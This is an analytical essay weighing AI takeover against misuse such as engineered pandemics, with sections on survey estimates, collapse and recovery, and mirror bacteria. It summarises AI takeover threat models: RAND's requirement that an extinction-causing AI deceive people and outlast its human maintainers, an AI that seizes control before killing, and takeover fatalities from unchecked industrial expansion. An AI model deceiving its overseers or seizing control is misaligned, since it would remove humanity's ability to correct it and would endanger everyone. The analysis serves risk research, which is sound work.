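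The median respondent gave the three kinds of takeover a combined 50%, while misuse had a median between 10% and 12.5%. On these figures, takeover is at least four times as likely as misuse. The five named causes look about equally likely when compared one at a time, because each had a median in that range, but three of them were kinds of takeover. If a survey had split misuse into terrorism, coups and sabotage and left takeover whole, takeover could have looked like one cause among equals. The medians for the three kinds of takeover add up to at most 37.5%, less than the combined 50%, which is another example of medians not adding.

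The result doesn't measure how likely the catastrophe is, and respondents' median confidence in it was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. "Other scenarios" had the highest single median, 20%, and some of those scenarios may have been further versions of takeover. The definition was also broad enough to cover any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, which might include a nuclear war that better AI would have prevented. Individual answers varied so much that at least one respondent gave 70% or more to each cause on the list, including misuse.

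## Whether a deliberate attack could reach everyone

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought it far less likely than biorisk experts did that an engineered epidemic that had killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. Neither group recorded its reasons. They may have disagreed about whether a disease could spread to every country, whether governments and doctors would stop it, or whether it could kill people in remote places.

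### How few people have to survive

Direct extinction is a demanding outcome because there are so many of us. If a disease reaches a share r of humanity and kills a share k of the people it reaches, then

survivors = 8 billion × (1 − r × k).

| Share reached (r) | Share of those who die (k) | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 400 million |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 8.8 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 800,000 |
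| 100% | 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

Some common infections reach more than 95% of a population, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). A disease that reached 95% of people worldwide and killed them all would still leave more people alive than now live in the United States. The 800,000 survivors in the third row are an example from Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND. He argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

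Those few thousand could include submarine crews, who spend months under water, peoples in the Amazon and on remote islands who avoid outsiders, and the few families who own shelters stocked with food. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* accepts that the far future matters enormously, but argues for giving biological risks a lower priority because they could kill huge numbers of people without threatening the species. Some of the effort would then go to AI risk. This reasoning covers only direct extinction, not the possibility that survivors fail to rebuild.

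Past epidemics mostly support the optimistic view that a deliberate attack would leave survivors. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Native American peoples who were exposed to several European diseases at once, without immunity to any of them. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population and the Western Abenaki 98%. A 98% loss worldwide would leave 160 million people alive. Disease has wiped out some amphibian species but just one mammal species on record, a rat that lived only on Christmas Island.

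But nobody designed those diseases. Natural selection often works against a pathogen that kills its hosts too efficiently, because dead hosts stop spreading it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that extreme lethality and extreme reach have each occurred in nature, though never together, and that biotechnology might combine them. The historical record, though good evidence about natural epidemics, is therefore much weaker evidence about an attacker who wants to kill everyone.

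### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon considered that attacker in RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, counting only the death of every human as extinction. They assessed whether an AI could succeed but not whether it would try, so the study gives no probability of extinction.

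They examined three means of killing and found that nuclear weapons would not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that people are too dispersed for the explosions to hit them all, the fires would put up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

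Engineered diseases came closer. The team thought these diseases could probably be made to kill nearly everyone they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. An AI would have to go after those communities separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion on whether this is a likely extinction risk: "we cannot rule out the possibility".

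The third case was deliberate overheating of the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Vermeer puts the quantity needed at less than the mass of plastic people make each year. The team did find "a true extinction threat" here, because a hot enough Earth has no refuges. This case came closest to refuting their hypothesis about AI, but they found it unclear what an AI would contribute, and it might contribute little.

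They concluded that in all three cases an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer thinks somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Today's AI would lack the last because, according to the study, its infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down" once a disease had killed enough people.

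The study is more useful for the obstacles it lists than for its conclusion, because it mostly assesses each means of killing alone. The Sociable quotes the study's warning that a capable attacker might use several together. If a disease left a million survivors, for example, the next method would only have to kill those survivors.

### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, thinks RAND chose the wrong threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had won control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. One comment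 below the post adds that there would be "no hurry", since the AI would have billions of years.

The Dutch example supports the argument more strongly than the Observatory's account suggests. The occupiers later murdered about 100,000 of the country's Jews, nearly 90 times as many people as died in the bombing, which they could do because they controlled the registers, the police and the railways. But foreign armies ended the occupation after five years. An AI that ruled everywhere would face no foreign armies, so the argument depends on an AI gaining that much control.

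The Observatory also objects that a superintelligent AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND picked. This objection is fair, but it makes the claim of danger hard to test. One reader asked for a concrete counterexample and said that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools. The same reader thought the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND set out to study techniques for killing everyone, not ways of taking power.

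RAND and the Observatory describe different chains of events. RAND's attacker strikes while people still run the world and can close harbours, develop treatments and cut off electricity. A terrorist group at the end of the misuse chain faces the same defences, as would a misaligned AI that tried to kill everyone without first taking over. In the takeover chain that the Observatory describes, the AI takes control before any killing.

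If takeover and misuse are both judged by whether they end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, the obstacles RAND describes therefore lower the estimate for misuse but barely change the one for takeover, because an AI that had permanently taken control would not need to find everyone on remote islands. If only extinction counts, the obstacles apply to both, but they matter less for an AI that has centuries to overcome them than for terrorists who may be dying of the disease themselves.

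### Ord's 1 in 30 and Thorstad's objections

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known high estimate for engineered pandemics, a 1 in 30 chance (about 3.3%) that they cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That is more than 300 times the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens, but Ord's figure also covers a collapse without recovery. His estimate for natural pandemics is 1 in 10,000.

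Ord's case rests largely on trends. The cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of 10,000 in little more than a decade. As a technique becomes cheap and easy, more people can use it, and a few of them may want to kill everyone. States might also develop, as a deterrent, a pathogen that threatened the whole world. The Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest so far, employed 9,000 scientists.

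Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, examines these arguments one at a time and finds that none supports a figure near 1 in 30. A group's wish to destroy humanity does not show that better technology will let it succeed. Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that, after 20 years, the Soviet programme had no weapon that would change the outcome of even one battle. A state that wants a deterrent already has nuclear weapons, which it can aim. A thousand-page American study of risky laboratory research modelled no outbreak with more than 80 million deaths, or 1% of humanity. As evidence on the response to outbreaks, Thorstad adds that restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut Covid-19 cases there by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020.

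Thorstad seems right that Ord's argument doesn't justify an estimate of 1 in 30. Ord shows how the risk could grow but says little about how a disease would reach the last isolated groups. But the weakness of Ord's argument isn't evidence that the risk is low, and the post gives little support for Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical. The two papers it cites for that claim concern amateur biology and terrorists' likely use of synthetic biology. As a reader of the post remarked, amateurs in 2085 will have tools that nobody could have studied in 2023. The tournament's seven biorisk experts put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%.

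Ord and Thorstad disagree less about natural pandemics than their tone suggests. Ord argues from the fossil record that all natural causes together pose less than a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, and attributes most of the remaining danger from natural pandemics to a permanent collapse of civilization. Thorstad welcomes the concession but sees no argument for Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 existential risk from natural pandemics, and doubts that 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would produce a single existential catastrophe. Another reader answered that the right test is 10,000 different pandemics, some far deadlier than Covid-19.

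### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie try to get a number from the record of past attacks. The deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, they take the chance that an attack kills more than x people to be

P(more than x deaths) = x^−0.5.

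An attack that kills over 1,000 people is then about three times rarer than one that kills over 100, and the same ratio holds between 100 million and a billion. For 5 billion deaths the formula gives 0.000014. They assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale leads to extinction, which makes the yearly risk

1 × 0.000014 × 0.10 = 0.0000014, or about 1 in 700,000.

A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 1 in 2 million. The two risks add up to about 0.019% per century, or 1 in 5,300. Ord's figure is roughly 175 times higher.

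The estimate is almost entirely extrapolation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, only one of which was fatal, killing five people. The formula extends the pattern to a death toll a billion times larger, so a small error in the exponent greatly changes the result. Changing the exponent from −0.5 to −0.6 makes 5 billion deaths nine times less likely, and changing it to −0.4 makes them nine times more likely.

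The formula also fits their own record badly at low death tolls. It gives a 100% chance that an attack kills at least one person, whereas 41 of the 42 incidents killed no one. If one attack a year is the right rate for all incidents, including hoaxes, the rate of lethal attacks should be about 40 times lower, and so should the estimated risk from terrorism.

Even a perfect power law could not show whether a disease would reach everyone, because it describes only how often death tolls of different sizes occur and doesn't account for islands, quarantines or vaccines. Their calculation accounts for these only through the assumed 10%, which is a guess at e in the formula p = c × g × e. In another model, they put the chance that a pandemic from risky laboratory research becomes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

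They acknowledge all this and offer the numbers only as orders of magnitude. They think their method probably errs on the low side, because past attackers had worse tools than future ones will, and they note that when an estimate is very low, doubt about the method tends to raise it. For example, if there were even a 1% chance that the true risk is 1% per century, that possibility alone would add 0.01 percentage points, about half their total. The extrapolation is a reason to doubt 1 in 30, but it can't support a number as precise as 1 in 5,300.

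### Mirror bacteria as a possible exception

Distance protects people from a disease that they catch from one another, but it might not protect them from mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts that an international group of scientists warned about such bacteria in *Science* in December 2024. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth relies mostly on one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

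Nobody has made mirror bacteria. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains that some scientists see them as an unprecedented global threat because they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. According to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, they might also have no natural predators and so multiply in the wild even where nutrients are scarce. An island that turned away every ship could still lose its crops and livestock if the bacteria arrived another way.

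The warning does not predict human extinction. Slides from a National Academies workshop describe a possible risk to "a substantial fraction of multicellular life", which may or may not include humans. According to the scientists' technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, vulnerable plants and animals could die out, and ecological countermeasures would have little realistic chance of preventing the harm.

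*Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, written a week after the warning, puts the chance that the danger is real at about 10%, up from effectively zero before its author read the report. For the danger to be real, several separate uncertainties would all have to turn out badly. Some existing antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, although nobody could treat every wild animal. If the danger is real, however, the post rates tens of millions of deaths about as likely as tens of thousands, because containment would probably fail.

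The post also argues that new risks usually turn out to be overestimated, because somebody who gives a danger a 10% chance of being real should expect to lower that number later nine times in ten. This is true, but it is no reason to lower the number now. In the tenth case the estimate rises to 100%, so the average of all ten is still 10%.

Mirror bacteria are hard to place in a comparison of takeover with misuse, because a catastrophe that began with a careless laboratory would be neither. RAND's team thought that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but with mirror bacteria an accident is much of the worry. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who co-wrote the technical report, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that it could be "devastating for the entire world" if mirror bacteria "unintentionally got out of control". According to the sceptical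 post, an attacker would gain little from them, since ordinary engineered organisms would be easier to make and dangerous enough.

Since the warning, most of the debate has been about prevention. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees nobody should make such organisms, but reports that stopping it is harder than it sounds. The scientists who issued the warning, some of whom once worked towards mirror life, don't believe anyone is now trying to build mirror bacteria, The Biologist reports. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urge American policymakers to start early on laws and treaties, and to treat countermeasures and resilience only as "constrained contingencies". In November 2026, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror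 Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection would help most before the bacteria had spread, because there might be little anyone could do afterwards.

### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

Historians could help show whether refuges would work by studying more closely how far past pandemics spread. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the 1918 influenza as having spread to virtually every human community, but American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no deaths from it. Neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. A full list of the places that escaped, with the reason for each, would show how often deliberate isolation works and how often people were merely lucky.

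The speed of the response is easier to test. If cases doubled every three days, one case would become about 1,000 after 30 days and a million after 60, so noticing the outbreak a month sooner would leave about a thousandth as many people to trace. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a series of crisis exercises to propose better biological surveillance and early warning. Such exercises show what officials would decide, and an unannounced drill with real laboratories and deliveries would also show how many days each step takes.

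Protective equipment can limit how much of humanity a disease reaches. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Snyder-Beattie proposes stockpiling enough gear to protect every American from respiratory infection. At the hoped-for price of $10 per person, with a shelf life of 20 years, it would cost 50 cents per person a year, or about $170 million for the whole country, compared with about $10 billion a year for missile defence. If a tenth of humanity had such equipment and it worked, a disease that spread only through the air could reach at most 90% of people, and 800 million would survive. Trials could measure how well the equipment works when ordinary people wear it for months.

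The independence of refuges is probably the most important unknown. Imagine 100 isolated groups, each with a 90% chance of dying. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003%.

If there is also a 10% chance of some shared weakness that would kill every group at once, the chance that all of them die rises to about 10%, nearly 4,000 times higher, and doubling the number of refuges would hardly change it. Shared weaknesses are easy to think of. Submarines have to return for food after a few months, Antarctic stations depend on ships and aircraft from the same few countries, and an opponent looking for survivors would look for all of them. Counting refuges is therefore of little use until somebody has checked how long each could last without deliveries and whether the people inside could tell when it was safe to come out.

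## Whether civilisation would recover from a collapse

An attack can cause permanent loss even if it spares every submarine crew and remote island. If an epidemic killed half of humanity, the four billion survivors might lose their electricity, clean water, fertiliser and governments, and their descendants might never get them back. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow for this when they write that a catastrophe must kill everybody "or prevent a long-term recovery" to cause extinction.

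### Adding a branch to the chain

The factor e, the chance that a global catastrophe goes on to permanent loss, therefore has two parts:

e = d + (1 − d) × k × n.

Here d is the chance that the catastrophe kills everyone directly, k is the chance that civilisation collapses if some people survive, and n is the chance that a collapsed civilisation never recovers. With invented values of 1% for d, 20% for k and 10% for n,

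e = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

Collapse accounts for about two thirds of that total. It is an extra branch, meaning another route to the same endpoint, so including it can never lower the probability of reaching that endpoint, whereas adding a link to a chain can never raise the chain's probability. Anyone who extends the misuse chain from 100,000 deaths to permanent loss has to add both the links and the branch, because omitting the links overstates the risk from misuse and omitting the branch understates it.

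The 2022 forecasting tournament did not cover a collapse without recovery, because its extinction question was only about whether fewer than 5,000 people would survive. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median estimates were 0.8% for a catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. If, for illustration, 2% of the catastrophes short of extinction led to a collapse with no recovery, the chance of permanent loss would rise from 0.01% to about 0.026% for pathogens and from 0.38% to about 0.415% for AI. AI would then be about 16 times as likely as pathogens to cause permanent loss, down from 38 times. Using the same 2% for both assumes that people could recover from an AI catastrophe as easily as from an epidemic, which understates the risk from AI.

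The branch also makes it harder to match periods. Nobody alive in 2100 could confirm that a collapse in 2060 was permanent, so the period has to apply only to the catastrophe, with no time limit on recovery. A recovery that took five thousand years would be a delay rather than a permanent loss. It would take up 0.0005% of the billion years that Parfit had in mind, and would matter to people who share his view mainly because something else could go wrong in the meantime.

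### Whether mass deaths would bring civilisation down

The closest precedent is the Black Death. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) cites estimates that it killed 30% to 60% of Europeans and 17% to 45% of humanity. The video channel A Happier World, which has summarised the chapter on collapse in William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, puts the global toll lower, at about a tenth. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little harm to the continent's technological and economic development.

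This is good evidence that a society can lose a third of its people and carry on, but weaker evidence about an industrial society, where cities depend on power stations, chemical plants and ports run by people far away. A medieval village that lost half its people still had its fields and people who knew how to work them. Beckstead adds that the plague struck before the rapid scientific and social progress of recent centuries, so it couldn't have interrupted that progress. The disasters that struck industrial societies, such as the 1918 influenza and the two world wars, each seem to have killed less than 5% of humanity. Beckstead compares us to someone with little experience of saplings who has to guess whether one that loses 40% of its branches will still become a great redwood.

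Hiroshima is a more modern precedent for recovery, but it could draw on the rest of Japan, whereas a worldwide collapse would leave nobody outside to send help. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the city's buildings, yet a bank reopened within days and the population recovered within a decade.

Few people have studied what would happen after a collapse. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. In a 2020 analysis of whether a collapse would wipe out the survivors within a generation, Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure, for more than six months, of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power and government.

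Rodriguez asked experts about a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves buildings and machines intact. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild technology from scratch, and several academics in a Princeton group on systemic risk think that many deaths, or fewer, would likely cause a collapse. They point out that global supply chains are efficient in normal times but break under large shocks. Most of the experts thought it extremely unlikely that every critical system would fail everywhere. Rodriguez agrees, because four billion survivors could probably keep some regions running.

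One expert mentioned a hypothesis that the economy would fail once 40% of people had died or stopped working, though Rodriguez found no written source for it. Including people who stop working matters in an epidemic, because fear could keep power station staff away from their jobs. However, an epidemic need kill only 10% of humanity to count as a global catastrophe. A k of 20% may be too high for an epidemic that kills just over 10% and too low for one that kills most people.

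The number of deaths may not be the best guide to k. Luke Kemp's chapter in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past societies, links fragility to inequality and extractive hierarchy. If that holds for industrial societies too, two countries could lose the same share of their population and fare very differently.

### Whether the survivors would last

After a collapse, survivors would first have to stay alive without the systems that used to feed them. Rodriguez estimates that leftover food and other supplies would last billions of people between a few months and a year. She expects violent competition to follow, which might cut four billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. The remaining supplies could then last those people for years, long enough for them to learn to farm, fish or hunt.

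Most of us have no idea how to do those things. More than 100 fit and well-equipped men on the Franklin expedition died slowly in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for millennia. But Rodriguez argues that one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and that even if only a tenth of them could keep farming, more than 50 million people would very likely have the skills and resources to survive. She also searched a best-selling survival handbook for the knowledge that various explorers had lacked, and found almost all of it.

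Her estimates depend on how many people are left and where they are:

| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Genetically, a population of 100 to 1,000 might be enough, and today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Bad harvests and storms are a greater danger to so few people than genetics. Survivors would be safer if they were scattered, because distant groups seldom suffer the same drought. If a nuclear winter confined everyone to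 one part of Australia, a single disaster could kill them all.

An epidemic would leave roads, tools and the climate as they were, so its survivors would have an easier time than those in the lower rows. Fear of infection might keep small groups apart, but Rodriguez doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid one another for a whole generation. She reports usually spending between one and ten hours on each part of the analysis, so the verdicts are best read as careful first guesses.

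### Whether they would industrialise again

Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that people take it up readily when the climate allows. It is harder to judge how readily people industrialise, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once and then spread so quickly that no other region had the chance to industrialise independently.

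Beckstead put the question to historians and got opposite answers. David Christian thought that a species able to pass on large amounts of knowledge would almost inevitably learn to use fossil fuels, and noted that four regions with little contact had developed along similar lines. Joel Mokyr thought that nobody would ever have built computers or made antibiotics without Europe's unusual scientific culture. Christian's four regions are stronger evidence that cities and states would return than that industry would, since only one of them industrialised by itself.

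Rodriguez quantifies this uncertainty in a draft from 2019 and 2020, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* She guesses that if history were rerun from the start of farming, industry would take about 10,000 years to appear on average, or about 90,000 if we were lucky the first time. She then assumes that survivors would progress 3 to 90 times faster because of what we leave behind, which gives 100 to 3,700 years to rebuild industry in the first case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the second.

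The speed-up is the weakest step. It is the product of five guesses, and the largest by far is that surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, would make recovery 5 to 10 times faster. Rodriguez calls this view very speculative. Mokyr's account gives a reason to doubt it, because a culture that arose once may be easy to lose. The other four guesses multiply to between about 0.5 and 9, so without the largest one, recovery could take twice as long as industrialisation did the first time.

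Books are a stronger reason for optimism. The world has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. An epidemic wouldn't destroy them. Survivors could read about germs, crop rotation and basic chemistry, all of which took our ancestors thousands of years to work out.

People can lose a skill even when its products survive. Builders largely forgot how to make concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing. Islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Small populations are especially prone to such losses, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers and a small group has few who surpass them. Books help least with skills that people learn by practice, such as surgery. Rodriguez accepts this, but expects the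 knowledge that matters most for survival and population growth to be easy to learn from books.

The most familiar worry is that we have already burned much of the coal that was easy to reach. Making steel, glass, cement and fertiliser takes a great deal of heat. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes Dartnell's answer to whether a society could industrialise without fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". The best hope would be to use wood for heat and renewable sources for electricity.

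Rodriguez replies that the coal isn't gone. The world's largest mine, North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's total output in 1850, and it is a surface mine that doesn't need very advanced technology. This seems a good answer for a collapse in the next few decades, at least for survivors who live near such a mine. The answer weakens with every year of mining, and Rodriguez doubts that there would be enough resources to rebuild after many collapses. A Happier World concludes that closing coal plants now would also leave fuel for any survivors.

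The most basic objection is that the population might never recover. Parfit's argument that killing everyone is far worse than killing 99% relies on the surviving 1% growing into a large population again. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested the case for prioritising extinction prevention against standard population models and concluded that it depends on the population at least partly recovering after a lesser catastrophe. If every later generation were instead smaller in the same proportion, a disaster that killed 99% of people would reduce the number of future lives by 99%. One that killed a tenth would reduce it by a tenth, even without a collapse.

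*Irrecoverable collapse*, a forum post, draws on Michael Geruso and Dean Spears's argument that technological progress depends on population. A small population might then produce too few inventions to support its own growth. Rodriguez expects soap, clean water and simple treatments for diarrhoea to keep far more children alive than in earlier farming societies, which would favour a rebound. But this would help only if people had enough children, and today's low birth rates are a poor guide to how many children families who farm by hand would have.

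### Putting a number on non-recovery

Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%, so n would be at most 3%. The reasoning is that only a natural disaster such as an asteroid would stop people who otherwise had unlimited time. If recovery takes T years on average, natural extinction takes N years on average, and each has a constant chance of happening in any year, then

n = T ÷ (T + N).

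The survival of the human genus so far suggests that the expected time to extinction (N) is at least 870,000 years. If N is 870,000 years and recovery time (T) is 33,000 years, the chance of extinction before recovery (n) is about 4%, close to Rodriguez's upper figure. The result is very sensitive to both N and T. The record of our own species alone gives an extreme lower limit for N of 14,000 years. If N were that low and recovery took 300,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed, the chance of recovery would fall to 4.5%.

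The range of 97% to 99.99% also omits the main worry, that civilisation might never recover, however long people waited. It includes lost skills, missing fuel and a shrinking population only as delays. Rodriguez has since come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mostly because extreme warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming harder than it was for the first farmers.

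Jehn (2024) is less confident about the final step. Jehn adds up the typical times needed to establish farming (about 2,000 years), build complex states (2,500) and industrialise (500), for a total of roughly 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These times come from societies that succeeded under good conditions, so they indicate how long recovery might take, not how likely it is. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely if the planet is still in reasonable shape, but calls anything further "quite uncertain".

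Jehn also describes a study in which Riris and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to trace populations over the past 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and societies that had declined more frequently recovered faster. Industrial civilisation has almost no experience of recovering from such declines. Local recoveries can also be slow. Rome didn't regain its ancient peak population until the 1930s.

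Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, considers unrecoverable collapse unlikely but impossible to rule out. Nobody has better evidence than that, so it makes sense to try several values of n. With d at 1% and k at 20%:

| Chance of never recovering (n) | Chance of permanent loss after a global catastrophe (e) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 8.9% |

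In the earlier illustration, takeover was over 30 times as likely as misuse to end in permanent loss. To reverse the order, g and e both had to be about six times larger, which puts e at 18%. If k is 20%, n would have to be about 86% to reach that, which is far more pessimistic than anyone quoted here. If k is 50%, an n of about 34% would be enough. Someone who thinks that industrial society is fragile and that the Industrial Revolution was a fluke could reasonably accept both of those last two figures.

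### Lasting damage without a collapse

Belfield thinks the political and ethical systems of a recovered world matter more than whether the world recovers. Beckstead makes a related argument about catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people. Many of the best scientists work in a few places, and if the catastrophe hit those places hardest, research might stall for decades. In that time, an authoritarian government could gain the advantage and use new technology to make its power permanent. Countries might go back to fighting one another, with better biological weapons than the Soviet Union had. Less careful people might build advanced AI in a more violent world, which would make misaligned takeover more likely.

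These routes add another branch. Let m be the extra chance of permanent loss that a catastrophe causes when civilisation does not collapse. Then

e = d + (1 − d) × [k × n + (1 − k) × m].

Even an m of 1% raises e from 3.0% to 3.8%, because most catastrophes in the example don't lead to collapse. The value of m must include only the chance added by the catastrophe, since humanity might have lost its future to AI or tyranny anyway.

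A catastrophe could also lower the risk. Survivors might take the next threat more seriously, or technology might fall back while institutions kept maturing, leaving people better prepared for advanced AI. Beckstead judges that these benefits don't outweigh the harm, partly because people learn narrow lessons from warnings. For example, people cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for pandemic defences, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Beckstead admits that this overall judgement would be hard to justify formally. It is also unclear how a disaster would produce worldwide tyranny. In the discussion of *Irrecoverable collapse*, one participant mentioned that some people think a different outcome to the Second World War could have left the whole world totalitarian. Another answered that a disaster might bring authoritarian rule to particular countries, but found it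 hard to see how one would lead to a totalitarian world government.

Beckstead concludes that, for most dangers, catastrophes with survivors threaten humanity's long-term future about as much as direct extinction does, because they are so much more likely. As a rough check, the superforecasters' medians imply that the two threats from engineered pathogens are equal if about 1.3% of catastrophes with survivors lead to permanent loss, which is easy to believe. For AI, the share would have to be about 22%, and Beckstead suggests that AI may be an exception. Under the biorisk experts' medians, the share for pathogens would have to be 50%, so the conclusion depends heavily on whose estimate of the risk of direct extinction one accepts.

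Beckstead also suggests, as the most debatable example, that deliberate misuse of advanced AI is arguably more likely than extinction by a misaligned AI. These are different outcomes, and Beckstead multiplies the probability of misuse by its chance of causing lasting damage before comparing them, rather than treating the likelier one as the larger danger. A simple ranking of mass-casualty misuse against takeover omits that step.

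This blurs the line between mass-casualty and existential endpoints but doesn't remove it. An epidemic that kills 800 million people can't be classed as either recoverable or existential on the day it ends, because it still has some chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. With an e of 3.8%, it is about 26 times less likely to involve permanent loss than an event that is certain to.

Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event", and most accounts of AI takeover fit that description. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI could also do permanent damage without a takeover, through many smaller harms such as misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use and economic disruption. Together these would weaken society until some shock caused a collapse from which it couldn't recover.

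Kasirzadeh describes a possible route but gives no probability for it and doesn't say how much weakening would be too much. Societies also repair themselves between shocks, so harms need not accumulate. If the account is right, though, k depends on the state of the society as well as on the epidemic. The same attacker with the same virus might have a 10% chance of bringing down a society with trusted institutions and a 40% chance with one that AI had already left divided and dependent on fragile systems. With d at 1%, n at 10% and m at zero, that difference would raise e from about 2% to 5%.

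## Whether takeover is permanent, and how many it would kill

The probability of the takeover scenario is also lower if it has to end in extinction. Carlsmith's fifth premise stops at permanent disempowerment, and people could live under AI rule for a very long time. Estimating the probability of extinction means also multiplying by the chance that a takeover kills everyone.

### How Greenblatt builds an estimate

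In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of people on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He counts some outcomes as deaths even though the person's body stays alive, such as an AI rewriting someone's preferences without consent. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years.

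The largest cause in his estimate is industrial expansion. AIs in control of the planet might build so much, so fast, that they boiled the oceans or used up the living world for energy and materials. If they didn't care about people at all, everyone would die as a by-product. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. A month is about one part in 12 billion of the billion years Parfit had in mind, so an AI might accept the delay even if it cared only slightly about humans.

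AIs might pick up some concern in training. Somebody else might also reward them for sparing us. Greenblatt has in mind aliens that the AIs meet later, or distant civilisations that they never meet but can still bargain with, each side acting on a prediction of what the other would do (known as acausal trade). He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85%, and the chance that a slight motive isn't enough at 20%:

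0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%.

A slight motive to spare people might not save them if the AIs are impatient, are racing one another, or never act on something so minor. Greenblatt then adjusts for the chance that AIs care a great deal about people or don't want to expand quickly, and estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

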